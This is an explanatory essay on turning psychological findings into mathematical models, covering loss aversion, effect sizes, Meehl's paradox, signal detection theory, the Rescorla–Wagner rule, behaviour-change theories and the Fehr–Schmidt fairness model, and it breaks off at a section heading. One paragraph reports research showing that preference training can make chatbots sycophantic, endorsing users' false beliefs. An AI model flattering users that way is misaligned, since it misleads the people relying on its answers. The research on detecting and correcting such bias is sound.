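# Turning psychological findings into mathematical models: the record of behavioural economics, the state of psychology, and human bias in AI training

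## What is the difference between knowing the direction of a bias and knowing its size?

Psychologists have documented many biases, which are ways that people's judgements and choices depart from accuracy or consistency. For example, people tend to mind losing a sum of money more than they enjoy winning it, and they put off tasks they intended to do. Most of these findings show only the direction of the error. A smaller number come with an equation and estimated values, which also give its size. Many of these come from behavioural economics, the branch of economics that builds psychological findings into its models of choice. The difference matters to anyone who wants to predict a choice or undo an error, including the developers who now train AI systems on human judgements.

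A directional finding shows which way an effect goes but not how large it is in general. Every experiment measures an effect of some size, but that size may not hold elsewhere. A magnitude-bearing model is an equation whose parameters have estimated values, so it predicts an effect's size as well as its direction. A parameter is a number that researchers estimate from data and expect to hold across situations, much as the same value for the strength of gravity applies to a falling stone and a pendulum.

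### An even chance of winning 150 or losing 100

Suppose a person can take or refuse a gamble with an even chance of winning 150 or losing 100. On average it pays 25. Economists describe such a choice in terms of utility, a number that stands for how much an outcome is worth to the person choosing. In the simplest version, a gain of 150 has a utility of 150, and a loss counts λ times as heavily as an equal gain. The number λ measures loss aversion, and λ = 1 means that the person has none. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives the value of the gamble:

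½ × 150 − ½ × λ × 100 = 75 − 50λ

Refusing is worth zero, so the person accepts only if λ is below 1.5.

Suppose psychologists have proved that λ exceeds 1. Someone with a λ of 1.2 accepts the gamble, since it is worth 15 to them, while someone with a λ of 2 refuses, since it is worth −25. The finding is true of both people, so it can't predict which of them will accept. Even a rough measurement may not help, since a λ between 1.3 and 1.7 is consistent with either choice. How precisely one needs to know λ depends on the gamble. If the prize were 500, anyone with a λ below 5 would accept.

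The equation can also be used to estimate λ from a person's choices. A person facing an even chance of winning G or losing L accepts when λ is below G/L. If she refuses a gamble to win 150 or lose 100, but accepts one to win 200 or lose 100, her λ lies between 1.5 and 2, assuming neither answer was a slip. One can then predict that she will refuse 120 against 100 and accept 500 against 200, where the ratio is 2.5, even if she has never seen either gamble. If she refuses the second, no single λ fits all her choices and the model is wrong about her, at least at those stakes.

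### Why an effect size is not a parameter

Psychologists do report sizes, usually as a standardised effect size. The most common is Cohen's d, the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. A d of 0.5 means the groups differ by half a standard deviation. Baguley (2009) explains in *Standardized or simple effect size* that the standard deviation depends on how the researcher measured the outcome, whom she sampled and how she designed the study, so dividing by it can make studies with different units seem more comparable than they are.

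Measurement error alone can change a standardised effect size such as d. If a perfect instrument would give a d of 0.50, one with a reliability of 0.64 (the share of the variation in scores that is not measurement error) would give 0.40 for the same people. The blog post *More on why I don't like standardised effect sizes* (2015) gives an example in which two teams find that testosterone produces exactly four more twists and turns per minute, but the second team reports a larger d because its measurements were more precise. A study's design can also change the standardised effect size. Baguley took one set of reading times and calculated the share of variation that an effect explained, using a common statistic that leaves out variation due to other effects. The share was 7.1 per cent when the times were treated as repeated measurements of the same people, but 3.7 per cent when they were treated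 as coming from separate people.

Standardising can reverse a comparison. One of Baguley's examples is negative priming, in which people respond more slowly to something they have just had to ignore. In one experiment, it slowed older adults by 86 milliseconds and younger adults by 53. But older adults' response times vary more, so the standardised effect, d, was 0.58 for the older group and 0.83 for the younger. A reader who saw only the standardised figures would conclude that the effect shrinks with age.

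Baguley advises reporting the raw difference in most cases, with a range of uncertainty, and keeping standardised figures for a few purposes, such as comparing similar effects on scales that have no common unit. That is sound, but a raw difference is not yet a parameter. The slowing of 86 milliseconds describes one task, and nobody can work out what it will be in the next one without an equation that states how it depends on the features of a task. A slope, such as the amount that people forget per hour of delay, is closer to a parameter because it ties the size of an effect to the size of its cause. The λ of the gamble goes further still, because the stakes appear in its equation and changing them changes the prediction in a definite way.

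### Meehl's paradox

A second weakness of directional predictions is that we learn little when they come true. The psychologist Paul Meehl (1967) observed in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* that better instruments and more data make it harder for a theory to pass a test in physics, but usually make it easier in psychology.

Meehl started from the way psychologists usually test a theory. A psychologist predicts from her theory that one group will score higher than another. She then runs a significance test, which calculates how often chance would produce a difference as large as the one she observed if the groups did not really differ. If chance would rarely do so, she rejects the hypothesis of no difference and counts the result in her theory's favour. But two groups of people hardly ever match exactly on anything, so with enough data some difference will nearly always turn up.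 Meehl and his colleague David Lykken were then analysing data on more than 55,000 Minnesota high-school seniors, with 45 miscellaneous variables such as birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking, and 91 per cent of the possible pairs of variables showed a statistically significant relationship.

Meehl then imagined drawing theories from one urn and experiments from another at random, so that the theories had no bearing on the results. The difference would still go the way the theory predicted half the time. An experiment able to detect 30 per cent of real differences would therefore give a worthless theory roughly a 15 per cent chance of success, and a perfect experiment would give it a 50 per cent chance.

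More precise measurement makes the test harder for a theory that predicts a specific number. Suppose any value of λ between 1 and 3 is equally likely beforehand, and a theory without merit predicts exactly 2. If researchers can measure λ to within 0.25 either way, the theory has a one in four chance of passing by luck. If they can measure it to within 0.05, the chance falls to one in twenty. A theory that predicted only that λ is above 1 would pass at either precision.

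Meehl conceded that his argument is less convincing for true experiments, in which researchers assign people to groups at random, though he thought some small difference would exist even there. A reader commenting on the blog post *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (2026), which restates the paradox, raised a better objection. When the opposite direction is a serious possibility, more data do make a directional test more demanding. If a theory predicts that a treatment loses its effect after a certain point, and many doctors expect the reverse, then getting the direction right is considerable support for the theory. The same reader noted that physical theories also contain constants that somebody had to measure, so their predictions are really narrow ranges. Both points seem correct, and they make Meehl's contrast a matter of degree. A predicted range or direction is a more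 demanding test when it rules out more of the plausible results, and a prediction of "more than zero" usually rules out few.

Eleven years later, in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, Meehl (1978) found that researchers in the "soft" areas of psychology, such as clinical, social and personality psychology, usually lost interest in a theory without refuting it or building on it. When he was a student, around 1940, the journals were full of work on "level of aspiration", the standard that people set for their own performance. By the 1970s, textbooks gave it a sentence or two at most. He also cited research on the "risky shift", the claim that groups take more risks than individuals. A reviewer of 196 papers on it concluded that ten years of research had left the original question open.

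Meehl laid part of the blame on the way reviewers add up directional results. They treat a theory with seven favourable tests and three unfavourable ones as well supported. Yet if the experiments were sensitive enough to detect every difference, chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in six. He compared this to a theory of climate that predicts rain at some time in April. Rain that month would impress nobody, but a theory that predicted 1.7 inches on the 4th and 2.3 inches on the 9th, and got several such figures about right, would deserve attention. Where exact numbers are out of reach, he thought a predicted rank order or curve shape was still a much riskier test than a predicted difference alone. He also listed twenty features of human psychology that make it hard to study, so he was not claiming that better tests would solve every problem.

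*Invisible hands and fine calipers* (Robinaugh, Haslbeck and colleagues, 2021) argues that little improved in the next four decades, partly because Meehl explained how to test precise theories but offered almost no help in constructing them. The paper's example is an influential account of panic attacks, in which bodily arousal makes people feel threatened, and feeling threatened raises their arousal further. The account gives the direction of both effects but doesn't specify the size or shape of either effect. Robinaugh and colleagues wrote it as equations in four ways, making each effect either a straight line or an S-shaped curve. After the same artificial push to arousal, one version settled at a moderate level of arousal and threat, while another produced a sudden surge that then died away, as a panic attack does. The directions alone therefore did not determine whether the theory predicts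 panic attacks.

### What a magnitude allows, and what it costs

The two effects in the panic model reinforce each other, but the need to know sizes is even clearer when effects oppose each other. Suppose the person offered the gamble is loss averse, with a λ of 2, and also overrates her luck. Loss aversion pushes her to refuse and optimism pushes her to accept, so we can't predict her choice from the directions alone, even if we have both right. With a λ of 2, she accepts if she puts her chance of winning above about 57 per cent, so she would accept if she believed it was 60 per cent but refuse if she believed it was 55 per cent.

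Correcting a bias also requires knowing its size. Suppose the same woman, now judging the odds correctly, says she would need to win at least 200 before risking 100 on an even chance. An adviser who regards loss aversion as a mistake (not everyone does) divides by her λ of 2 to find what she would ask for without it, and gets 100. If the adviser had guessed a λ of 1.2, the corrected figure would be 167 and most of the bias would remain. A guess of 4 would give 50, and the adviser would steer her into gambles that lose money on average. An adviser who knows only that λ exceeds 1 cannot tell whether a given correction would help or harm her.

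Developers of AI systems face a version of this problem when they train chatbots partly on the judgements of raters, people who compare two answers and pick the better one. A second system, the reward model, learns from those picks to score any answer, and the developers then train the chatbot to raise its score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed what happens when raters favour answers that agree with the user's stated beliefs. The reward model can come to score agreement above correction, and training then makes the chatbot endorse false beliefs more often. Their remedy subtracts a penalty for agreement from the score, and they derive the smallest penalty that would prevent this increase. A smaller penalty would leave some of the added sycophancy in place, and one that is too large could discourage the chatbot from agreeing with users who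 are right. Hiring more raters would not remove the bias, because averaging over many judgements reduces only noise, meaning error that varies from one judgement to the next. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that raters who work under the same conditions may err in the same direction, in which case checking that they agree with one another will not remove the error.

Putting a number on a bias can also make the finding seem more precise than it is. An estimate of λ usually comes with a margin of error, but that margin normally accounts only for chance variation in who took part and how they answered, not for the possibility that the equation is wrong. Another problem is that researchers may neglect whatever the equation leaves out. The formula for the gamble does not account for people who suspect a trick or cannot spare 100 this month. These people will refuse the gamble,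 and a researcher who fits the formula to their refusals will record a high λ that partly reflects distrust and poverty, not just loss aversion.

The post *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* shares this worry and advises psychologists against imitating physics. It counts even prospect theory, the best-known model of loss aversion, among the "gross oversimplifications" that serve as guides to thinking. It recommends that researchers build the best model they can, expect it to fail and replace it when it does. This is a reason to be cautious about believing a model, but researchers still need one with numbers, because it is hard to tell when a model without them has failed. Meehl had similar reservations. In 1967 he warned against constructing quantified theories prematurely, and in *Power of Quantitative Thinking* (1998) he complained that economics has both measurements and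 mathematical concepts but only tenuous links between them. He also admired work without equations. In 1978 he noted that the 23 volumes of Freud's collected works report no experiments, but said he would still take Freud's clinical observations over most people's significance tests.

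## How much of psychology has been put into mathematics?

Parts of psychology have had working equations for more than a century. According to Weber's law, which dates from the nineteenth century, the smallest change a person can notice in a stimulus is a fixed fraction of its original size. Someone who can just tell 102 grams from 100 will need about 204 grams to notice a difference from 200. The fraction varies from one sense to another, and the law fails for very faint stimuli, but within its range it gives numerical predictions that anyone can check.

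Most such equations come from the study of perception, memory, learning and simple choices. *Lack of theory building and testing impedes progress* (Fried, 2021) names cognitive and mathematical psychology as exceptions in a discipline whose theories are usually loose verbal accounts. The Association for Psychological Science's *Surrogates for Theory* describes much of psychology as split into two camps, one of which builds computational or analytic models.

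### Signal detection theory

Signal detection theory, which psychologists took over from radar engineering in the 1950s, separates two causes of error that a percentage of correct answers mixes. A radiologist checking scans for tumours, for example, may make mistakes because she can't tell which scans show one, or because she is too ready or too reluctant to report one.

The theory assumes that each scan gives her an impression of some strength. The strength follows a bell curve for healthy scans and another of the same width, but with a higher average, for scans with tumours. Her sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. She reports a tumour whenever the impression is stronger than some cut-off. Her criterion, c, is the position of this cut-off measured from the midpoint between the averages. She is reluctant to report a tumour when c is positive and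 quick to report one when it is negative.

Researchers can calculate both numbers from her hit rate H (the share of tumours she reports) and her false-alarm rate F (the share of healthy scans in which she reports one):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.69) is about 0.5 and z(0.07) is about −1.5. A radiologist with 69 per cent hits and 7 per cent false alarms therefore has a d′ of 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 and a c of −½ × (0.5 − 1.5) = 0.5. The table compares her with two colleagues on a set of scans, half of which show tumours.

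| Radiologist | Hits | False alarms | Correct answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 69% | 7% | 81% | 2 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 93% | 31% | 81% | 2 | −0.5 |
| Clara | 69% | 31% | 69% | 1 | 0 |

Anna and Ben are right equally often but make opposite errors. Clara finds as many tumours as Anna, but she is worse at telling scans with tumours from scans without them, and moving her cut-off would not improve that.

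The theory also gives the best criterion for a given situation, and so the size and direction of a person's bias. If only errors do harm, the best c is ln(r)/d′, where r is the number of healthy scans per tumour multiplied by the ratio of the harm of a false alarm to the harm of a miss. Suppose one scan in ten shows a tumour. If both errors are equally harmful, r is 9 and the best c for Anna is about 1.1, so her criterion of 0.5 makes her too quick to report tumours. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, r is 1 and the best c is zero, so the same criterion makes her too reluctant.

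The theory can also fail a test. If the hospital starts to penalise misses more heavily, Anna's c should fall while her d′ stays at 2. If c fell to zero, she would have 84 per cent hits and 16 per cent false alarms. In memory experiments, the two bell curves usually have different widths, so researchers add a parameter for the difference.

Drift-diffusion models also account for how long a decision takes. In these models, a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries, and then answers. Gathering evidence faster makes answers quicker and more accurate, while wider boundaries make them slower but more accurate. With enough response times, a researcher can therefore tell whether someone is slow because she is careful or because she finds the task hard.

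### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published an equation for learning by association, as when a rat learns that a tone comes before a shock. Let V be the strength of the association between tone and shock. After each trial,

new V = old V + a × (R − total V)

R is the strongest association the outcome can support, here 1 when the shock comes and 0 when it does not. Total V is the sum of the associations of all the cues present on that trial, so the bracket measures how far the outcome differed from what the rat expected. The learning rate, a, is the share of that difference that the rat learns in one trial.

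With a learning rate of 0.3, V grows as follows:

- Trial 1: 0 + 0.3 × (1 − 0) = 0.30
- Trial 2: 0.30 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.51
- Trial 3: 0.51 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.51) = 0.66

The rat learns less each time because the shock surprises it less. Suppose the experimenter adds a light to the tone on trial 4. The tone already predicts 0.66 of the shock, so the light gains only 0.3 × 0.34 = 0.10, instead of the 0.30 it would have gained alone. If the tone already predicted the shock completely, the light would gain nothing. Psychologists had found this effect, called blocking, a few years earlier, and it puzzled anyone who thought that animals learn simply from two things occurring together.

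The rule also predicts that a rat can become less afraid of two cues even though a shock follows them every time. If researchers train a rat with the tone alone and the light alone until each has a V of 1, then present both together with the usual single shock, the total is 2, the difference from R is −1, and each cue's V falls to 0.7. Experiments have found this drop in fear. A verbal theory that pairing strengthens association would predict the opposite.

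The rule also fails to explain why a response that has died away tends to come back after a rest, which Pavlov had already observed. When the shocks stop, R is 0 and V declines towards zero, as if the rat were unlearning the association. Rescorla and Wagner also didn't specify how much fear a V of 0.51 should produce. They assumed only that a higher V means more responding, so their predictions about behaviour were mostly about order and direction, not size. Later researchers added a formula that turns V into the probability of a choice, which lets them estimate a learning rate for each person. *Modeling Trait Anxiety* discusses models of this kind, along with drift-diffusion models, as ways to study how anxious people learn and decide.

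### Seventy-six theories of behaviour change

Elsewhere in psychology, a theory is more often a diagram of boxes joined by arrows. The most thorough inventory of theories covers behaviour change, the field concerned with getting people to do things like stop smoking or take their medicine. In *An ontology-based modelling system (OBMS) for representing behaviour change theories*, Hale, Hastings and colleagues (2020) put 76 of the 83 theories listed in an earlier review into a common format, breaking each into three-part statements such as "intention influences behaviour".

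At least two researchers independently picked out each theory's constructs, the things it is about, such as intention or self-efficacy (a person's belief that she can do something). One of them drew a diagram, and the team sent it to the theory's author or to another expert. Fifty of the 69 people they contacted replied. The team counted silence as approval, which is generous, but feedback changed 36 of the 71 new diagrams. The team left out Pavlov's theory of classical conditioning, from which the Rescorla–Wagner rule descends, because it concerns bodily and emotional responses rather than behaviour.

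The average theory has 20 constructs and 31 links, and no theory has more than 89 links. About 80 per cent of the construct names (1,028 of 1,290) occur in only one theory, even though the search counted partial matches, such as "behaviour" within "coping behaviour".

The 80 per cent figure is based on names. About a fifth of the theories never use the word "behaviour", and some of those use "action" for much the same thing. *Evaluating the effectiveness of behavior change techniques in health-related behavior* mentions an earlier tally of more than 1,700 constructs in the original 83 theories, many of which it describes as the same as or similar to constructs in other theories. So the theories probably differ less in substance than in vocabulary. Nobody yet knows how much less, because Hale and colleagues left matching the definitions for later work.

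Hale and colleagues' counts for each type of link add up to 2,370. Some 970 of these are definitional, meaning only that one construct is part of another or a type of it. About 1,300 are causal, or 17 per theory, and only 158 of those are labelled as positive or negative. In many cases the sign is obvious, as when self-efficacy influences exercise, but strictly speaking most of the links aren't directional findings.

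None of the links has a strength attached, partly because the database's format has no place for one. Even the rational addiction model, which economists originally wrote as equations, appears there as arrows without numbers. The missing numbers therefore do not prove that all 76 theories lack them, though few of the others are known for their equations.

The behavioural scientist Nettle, in *It probably is that bad*, a blog post about the database, explains why missing strengths matter so much in a theory with many links. Take an invented theory about health warnings. Fear of illness makes smokers try to quit, but it also makes them avoid thinking about smoking, and avoidance makes them less likely to quit:

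```
fear ──(+)──> quitting
fear ──(+)──> avoidance ──(−)──> quitting
```

If the effects are straight lines, nothing else connects the three, and every variable is measured in standard deviations, the correlation between fear and quitting is the direct effect plus the product of the two effects along the indirect path. Three sets of strengths, all with the signs that the theory requires, give three different results:

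| Fear → quitting | Fear → avoidance | Avoidance → quitting | Correlation of fear and quitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.75 | 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 |

A researcher who measures only fear and quitting can't refute this theory, whatever she finds. If she also measures avoidance, she can separate the two paths and check the sign of each, so the theory can be tested. But that requires a good measure of avoidance and no other important path, and a theory with 17 causal links has many paths. Nettle also points out that someone testing 31 links at the usual 5 per cent threshold is bound to find a significant result. Even if none of the links existed, she would have about an 80 per cent chance of finding at least one, assuming the tests were independent.

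### How articles in a leading journal use theory

Behaviour change might be an unusually untidy field. *A decade of theory as reflected in Psychological Science (2009–2019)* (McPhetres, Albayrak-Aydemir and colleagues, 2021) examined a journal that covers the whole discipline and lists theoretical significance among its main criteria for publication. A computer search of the text of all 2,225 articles from those years that tested original data found the word "theory" in 54 per cent of them.

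Ten trained coders then examined the 1,605 articles that contained "theory" or "theories". Two coders, who did not know the study's purpose, independently judged whether each article named a specific theory and whether it claimed to test a prediction from one, and a third person settled disagreements. About a third of these articles (24 per cent of the whole sample) named a specific theory, and only 15 per cent (11 per cent of the whole sample) claimed to test a theory's prediction.

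The last figure is shaky. The two coders initially agreed on 74 per cent of articles, but most of that agreement would have arisen by chance, because the answer was usually no. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.24. McPhetres and colleagues blame the articles' vague references to theories. They may be right, but a different team could still have arrived at a noticeably different percentage. The journal also limited articles to 2,000 words, which gave authors a reason to leave theory out.

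In a separate count, the team found 359 theories mentioned by name, most of them in only one article each. The two most common, signal detection theory (27 mentions) and prospect theory (21), have equations. Attachment theory, about the bonds between children and their carers, came third with 17. This suggests formal theories last better than verbal ones, although even signal detection theory appeared in only about one article in eighty.

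The audit does not show how much of the research was mathematical. The coders did not search for the word "model", because it has too many meanings, so an article that fitted a drift-diffusion model but never mentioned theory would have counted as having no theory. They recorded the main kind of data in each of the 1,605 articles. Fifty-five per cent relied on questionnaires and other self-reports, and 28 per cent on observed behaviour, including response times. Articles based mainly on computational modelling went into a residual category along with articles that presented new methods, and this category made up 5 per cent of the total.

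No one seems to have counted psychology's formal models or worked out what share of its theories have one. *The PsychoModels Database* (Nak, Volz and colleagues, 2025) describes the nearest thing to a register, a database for exchanging formal models. A list of models would not give that share without a list of the theories that lack them, and the work on behaviour change shows how laborious such a list is for even one field. Wulff (2025) proposes that large language models could complement human experts in turning verbal theories into formal ones, which would at least reduce the labour.

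### The dispute over a theory crisis

Many psychologists now write about a "theory crisis", and most recommend formal theory as the remedy. Fried calls a theory weak if it omits the shape of the relationship between two variables, the conditions under which an effect occurs and the effect's size. A weak theory is hard to refute because its defenders can always explain a failure afterwards, for instance by suggesting that an unmeasured difference between two studies changed the result.

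Psychology journals are full of statistics, but Fried argues that a statistical model that fits the data is not the same as a theory of what produced them. His example concerns why symptoms or test scores go together. They may share a hidden cause, as when someone does well on many mental tests because she has high general intelligence. Or they may cause one another, as when brooding leads to insomnia and insomnia to fatigue. Fried simulated 10,000 people whose ten scores influenced one another directly, with no hidden cause, and found that the hidden-cause model fitted the data almost perfectly. When he generated the scores from a hidden cause instead, the model in which scores influence one another also fitted almost perfectly. In both cases, a researcher who took the good fit as support for her theory would have been wrong, and more data would not have helped.

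Robinaugh and colleagues make a similar case using the tendency of couples to be about equally attractive. People may look for a partner who matches them. Or everyone may want the most attractive partner available, in which case the most attractive people pair off and leave the others to each other. Both accounts predict a positive correlation between partners' attractiveness. To tell the accounts apart, researchers have to work out in detail what each would produce, and Robinaugh and colleagues recommend that they do this by simulating one population for each rule.

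The verbal theory of panic attacks that Robinaugh and colleagues put into equations has since become a full model. *Advancing the network theory of mental disorders* (2024) presents it, and a supplement, *A Detailed Overview of Model Equations*, sets out the formulas. Each minute, bodily arousal changes by

0.5 × (perceived threat + disturbance − bodily regulation − arousal)

where the disturbance may be something like a cup of coffee. Perceived threat depends in turn on arousal, along an S-shaped curve whose position depends on how dangerous the person believes arousal to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. At an arousal of 0.4, someone whose belief stands at 0.5 settles at a perceived threat of about 0.16, while someone whose belief stands at 1 reaches about 0.95. If one leaves out disturbance and regulation, the next minute brings the first person's arousal down to 0.28 and sends the second person's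 up to 0.67. Only the second person is on the way to a panic attack.

The belief changes at most once a day, and only after a day when fear was strong enough. If the person escaped from the situation, the belief moves a quarter of the way towards the highest threat she felt. If she stayed, it shrinks by a tenth. Starting from 0.5, a frightening day with a peak threat of 0.9 leaves the belief at 0.6 if she fled and 0.45 if she stayed. These rules express numerically a familiar idea in therapy, that running away from a fear maintains it.

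The model can explain several core features of panic disorder, and building it exposed gaps in the evidence that the verbal theory had hidden. These are real gains, but the model cannot yet be relied on to predict magnitudes. It has more than thirty parameters, most of them set to round numbers, which the supplement presents as default values without describing any attempt to estimate them from patients. The article tests the model against five general patterns related to panic disorder. With so many adjustable numbers, reproducing these patterns is a modest test, much weaker than predicting how many attacks a given patient will have next month.

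Some psychologists reject the talk of crisis. *There Is No Theory Crisis in Psychological Science*, which was forthcoming in a journal of theoretical psychology in early 2025, points out that critics have known about the weaknesses for decades, whereas a crisis should be temporary. It predicts that theories of human behaviour will always fall short of the standards of the physical sciences because the subject is so complex. *Redefining Science* also attributes the shortfall to complexity, and rejects the common excuse that psychology is a young science. It argues that researchers who study complex phenomena face an extreme trade-off between generality and precision. If so, a psychologist can have an equation that is accurate for one task or a loose statement that covers many, but should not expect an equation that is accurate for many tasks.

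The article against the crisis nevertheless recommends more formal modelling, for rigour and prediction. It adds that models are not theories, because only theories provide explanations. Signal detection theory, despite its name, is a model in this sense. It measures how reluctant Anna is to report a tumour but does not explain what made her reluctant. One can accept this distinction and still want the measurement, so the two sides are closer on whether to do more formal modelling than their titles suggest.

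Oude Maatman (2025), in *Psychology's Theory Crisis, and why formal modelling cannot solve it*, agrees that psychological theories are hard to test but doubts that equations will solve the problem. Theories are hard to test because many of them can predict the same result, and because every experiment also depends on assumptions about measurement, design and the people taking part. A prediction may fail because one of these assumptions is wrong. Suppose a theory relates stress to memory. Some researchers define stress as a state of the body and others as a feeling, and whether the hormone cortisol is a good measure of it depends on the definition. Writing the theory as an equation does not settle that question. Oude Maatman fears that formal modelling could make matters worse if psychologists adopt it in place of careful verbal argument.

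He is right that an equation is not enough. But he also accepts that fewer rival theories can match a precise prediction than a vague one, so precise predictions reduce the first difficulty but not the second.

Nettle's more basic objection is that equations are of little use if the things they relate are "flaky". He compares the 76 theories to 76 versions of chemistry, with most building blocks appearing in only one version. One theory in the database, for example, treats "motivation to comply" and "health intention" as separate causes. Suppose a researcher finds a correlation of 0.4 between them. One might influence the other, or a question meant to measure the first might partly measure the second. They might be the same thing under two names, or neither might be real. A formula linking them would give a precise value for a relationship that may not exist.

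Nettle thinks the more stable constructs come from biology or from computational theories that have already made detailed predictions about simpler problems. The older equations seem to fit this pattern. Signal detection theory defines sensitivity, d′, through hits and false alarms, so nobody had to settle what the word means in ordinary language before measuring it. Researchers can also check whether d′ stays the same when the rewards change, and if it didn't, they would have reason to drop it. Most of the 1,290 constructs have never been tested this way, and it is hard to see how they could be until somebody specifies what should stay constant.

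## How do behavioural economists turn a finding into a model?

Behavioural economists seldom build a model of a psychological finding from scratch. They usually take a model that economists already use, add a number that represents the finding, and estimate the number from people's choices. The economist Matthew Rabin calls the result a portable extension. He proposed the method in *An Approach to Incorporating Psychology into Economics* (2013) and defended it the same year in *Incorporating Limited Rationality into Economics*. As he taught it at a summer school, in the slides *Matthew's Lectures* (2016), it comes to roughly five steps:

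1. Take a standard model, with all its assumptions.
2. Look through a broad range of evidence for a regular and important way in which people depart from the model, and add a parameter for it.
3. Write the equation so that one value of the parameter, usually 0, 1 or infinity, gives back the standard model.
4. Use only information that the standard model already uses, such as the sums at stake, so that the new model makes a prediction wherever the old one does.
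5. Estimate the parameter, with a margin of error.

The third step turns the standard model into a claim about a number, which data can contradict. The fourth makes the model portable, though Rabin concedes that almost every model falls somewhat short of this. Suppose an economist proposes that people turn down unfair offers when they feel insulted enough. She can't predict what they will do in a new situation until she has measured how insulted they feel there. If she assumes instead that the insult depends on the gap between two people's payoffs, anyone who knows the payoffs can make the prediction.

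The fifth step is structural estimation, which means fitting the parameters of an explicit model of choice to data instead of only comparing group averages. DellaVigna (2018) argues in *Structural Behavioral Economics* that this work benefits from having a few behavioural models with few parameters, partly because different teams can then estimate the same parameters and compare their results.

Rabin wants models to have both power and scope. A model has power if it rules out much of what people might do, and scope if it makes predictions outside the setting that inspired it. The theory that people care about fairness in some way applies everywhere but rules out almost nothing. A curve that fits one experiment perfectly and applies to no other has power but no scope. Rabin was inspired by game theorists such as David Kreps, whose concepts yield predictions in thousands of situations Kreps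 never thought about.

### Why economists had something to extend

The method needs a standard model that already covers many situations, and economists had one. In it, a person picks the option with the highest probability-weighted utility, as in the gamble for 150 or 100. In a game, each player does this while correctly anticipating what the others will do, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. Fudenberg (2006), in *Advancing Beyond Advances in Behavioral Economics*, rates this model highly for generality and ease of use, though some of its predictions are very inaccurate. Behavioural economists could therefore concentrate on those errors. Thaler (2016) likewise wants to keep the standard theories as building blocks and add descriptive theories derived from data.

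The standard model also supplies a natural starting value for each new parameter. For example, someone who cares only about her own money gives other people's money a weight of zero. Most psychological theories have no equivalent. To add a parameter for self-efficacy to a theory of exercise, a psychologist would first need an equation for how much people exercise, but the 76 theories of behaviour change mostly consist of arrows showing which factors influence which. The older mathematical parts of psychology do have natural starting values. In signal detection theory, for example, the extra parameter for unequal bell curves is the ratio of their widths, and a ratio of 1 gives the original theory.

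Because economists start from the standard model, they tend to neglect findings that don't translate into a number within it. Fudenberg notes that experimenters can change how much people care about others' payoffs by letting them make speeches beforehand, or by using a quiz to decide who gets which role. Yet most formal models of fairness leave out such context.

### A number for fairness

In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about her own money will accept any positive offer, and a proposer who expects this will offer as little as possible. Real responders often reject low offers. The directional finding is that people will give up money to avoid an unfair division.

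In 1999 Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, extended the standard model to cover it. For two players, a person's utility is

own payoff − a × (amount by which she is behind) − b × (amount by which she is ahead)

If a and b are both 0, she is selfish, as the standard model assumes. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so a is at least as large as b. They also kept b below 1, because someone with a higher b would throw away her own money just to reduce her lead.

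Suppose the proposer offers s, which is less than half of the 10. He keeps 10 − s, so the responder is behind by 10 − 2s, and accepting gives her a utility of

s − a × (10 − 2s)

Rejecting gives her 0, since both players then have nothing, so she rejects the offer when s is below 10a/(1 + 2a). With an a of 0.5 she rejects anything below 2.50, and with an a of 1 anything below 3.33. No value of a makes her reject an equal split, or accept an offer of 2 but reject an offer of 3, so the model rules out some behaviour and can be tested.

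People differ, and Fehr and Schmidt allowed for four values of a. According to Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, they chose the share of people with each value to match earlier ultimatum experiments. From these shares one can work out how a proposer who cares only about money would do, on average, if he offered just enough to satisfy each type:

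| a | Share of responders | Lowest acceptable offer | Responders who accept it | Proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | just above 0 | 30% | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 2.50 | 60% | 4.5 |
| 1 | 30% | 3.33 | 90% | 6.0 |
| 4 | 10% | 4.44 | 100% | 5.6 |

A selfish proposer does best by offering 3.33. A proposer who dislikes being ahead offers more, 4.44 if his b is 0.25 and an even split if it is 0.6. With the mix of b values that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, the average offer is about 4.3. Gabaix (2004), in *14.127 Behavioral Economics. Lecture 11*, puts the typical offer lower, at about 3. But neither figure provides much of a test of the model, because Fehr and Schmidt chose the numbers with ultimatum experiments in mind. A better test is whether the same numbers work in a different game.

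One such game has several proposers competing for a single responder, who takes the highest offer. In experiments she ends up with practically all the money, and nobody seems to care about fairness. The model can explain this without changing a or b. With more than two players, it averages the gaps over the other players. Suppose there are two proposers, one of them has offered 8, and his rival has an a of 1 and a b of 0.5. If the rival lets the offer stand, he gets nothing and is behind the others by 2 and 8, which gives him a utility of −5. If he offers 8.1 and wins, he keeps 1.9. He is then 6.2 behind the responder and 1.9 ahead of the other proposer, so his utility is

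1.9 − 1 × 6.2/2 − 0.5 × 1.9/2 = −1.7

A proposer who dislikes inequality still outbids his competitor, because he can't prevent the inequality and can only avoid being the one left with nothing. The same reasoning applies at every offer, so the bidding continues until the responder gets the full 10.

The standard model also predicts this result. The extension improves on it by explaining behaviour in the ultimatum game while keeping this correct prediction. Fehr and Schmidt also applied the extension to cooperation. People exploit the contributions of others, but they will keep contributing if they can punish those who don't, even when punishing costs them money.

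### How well the fairness numbers hold up

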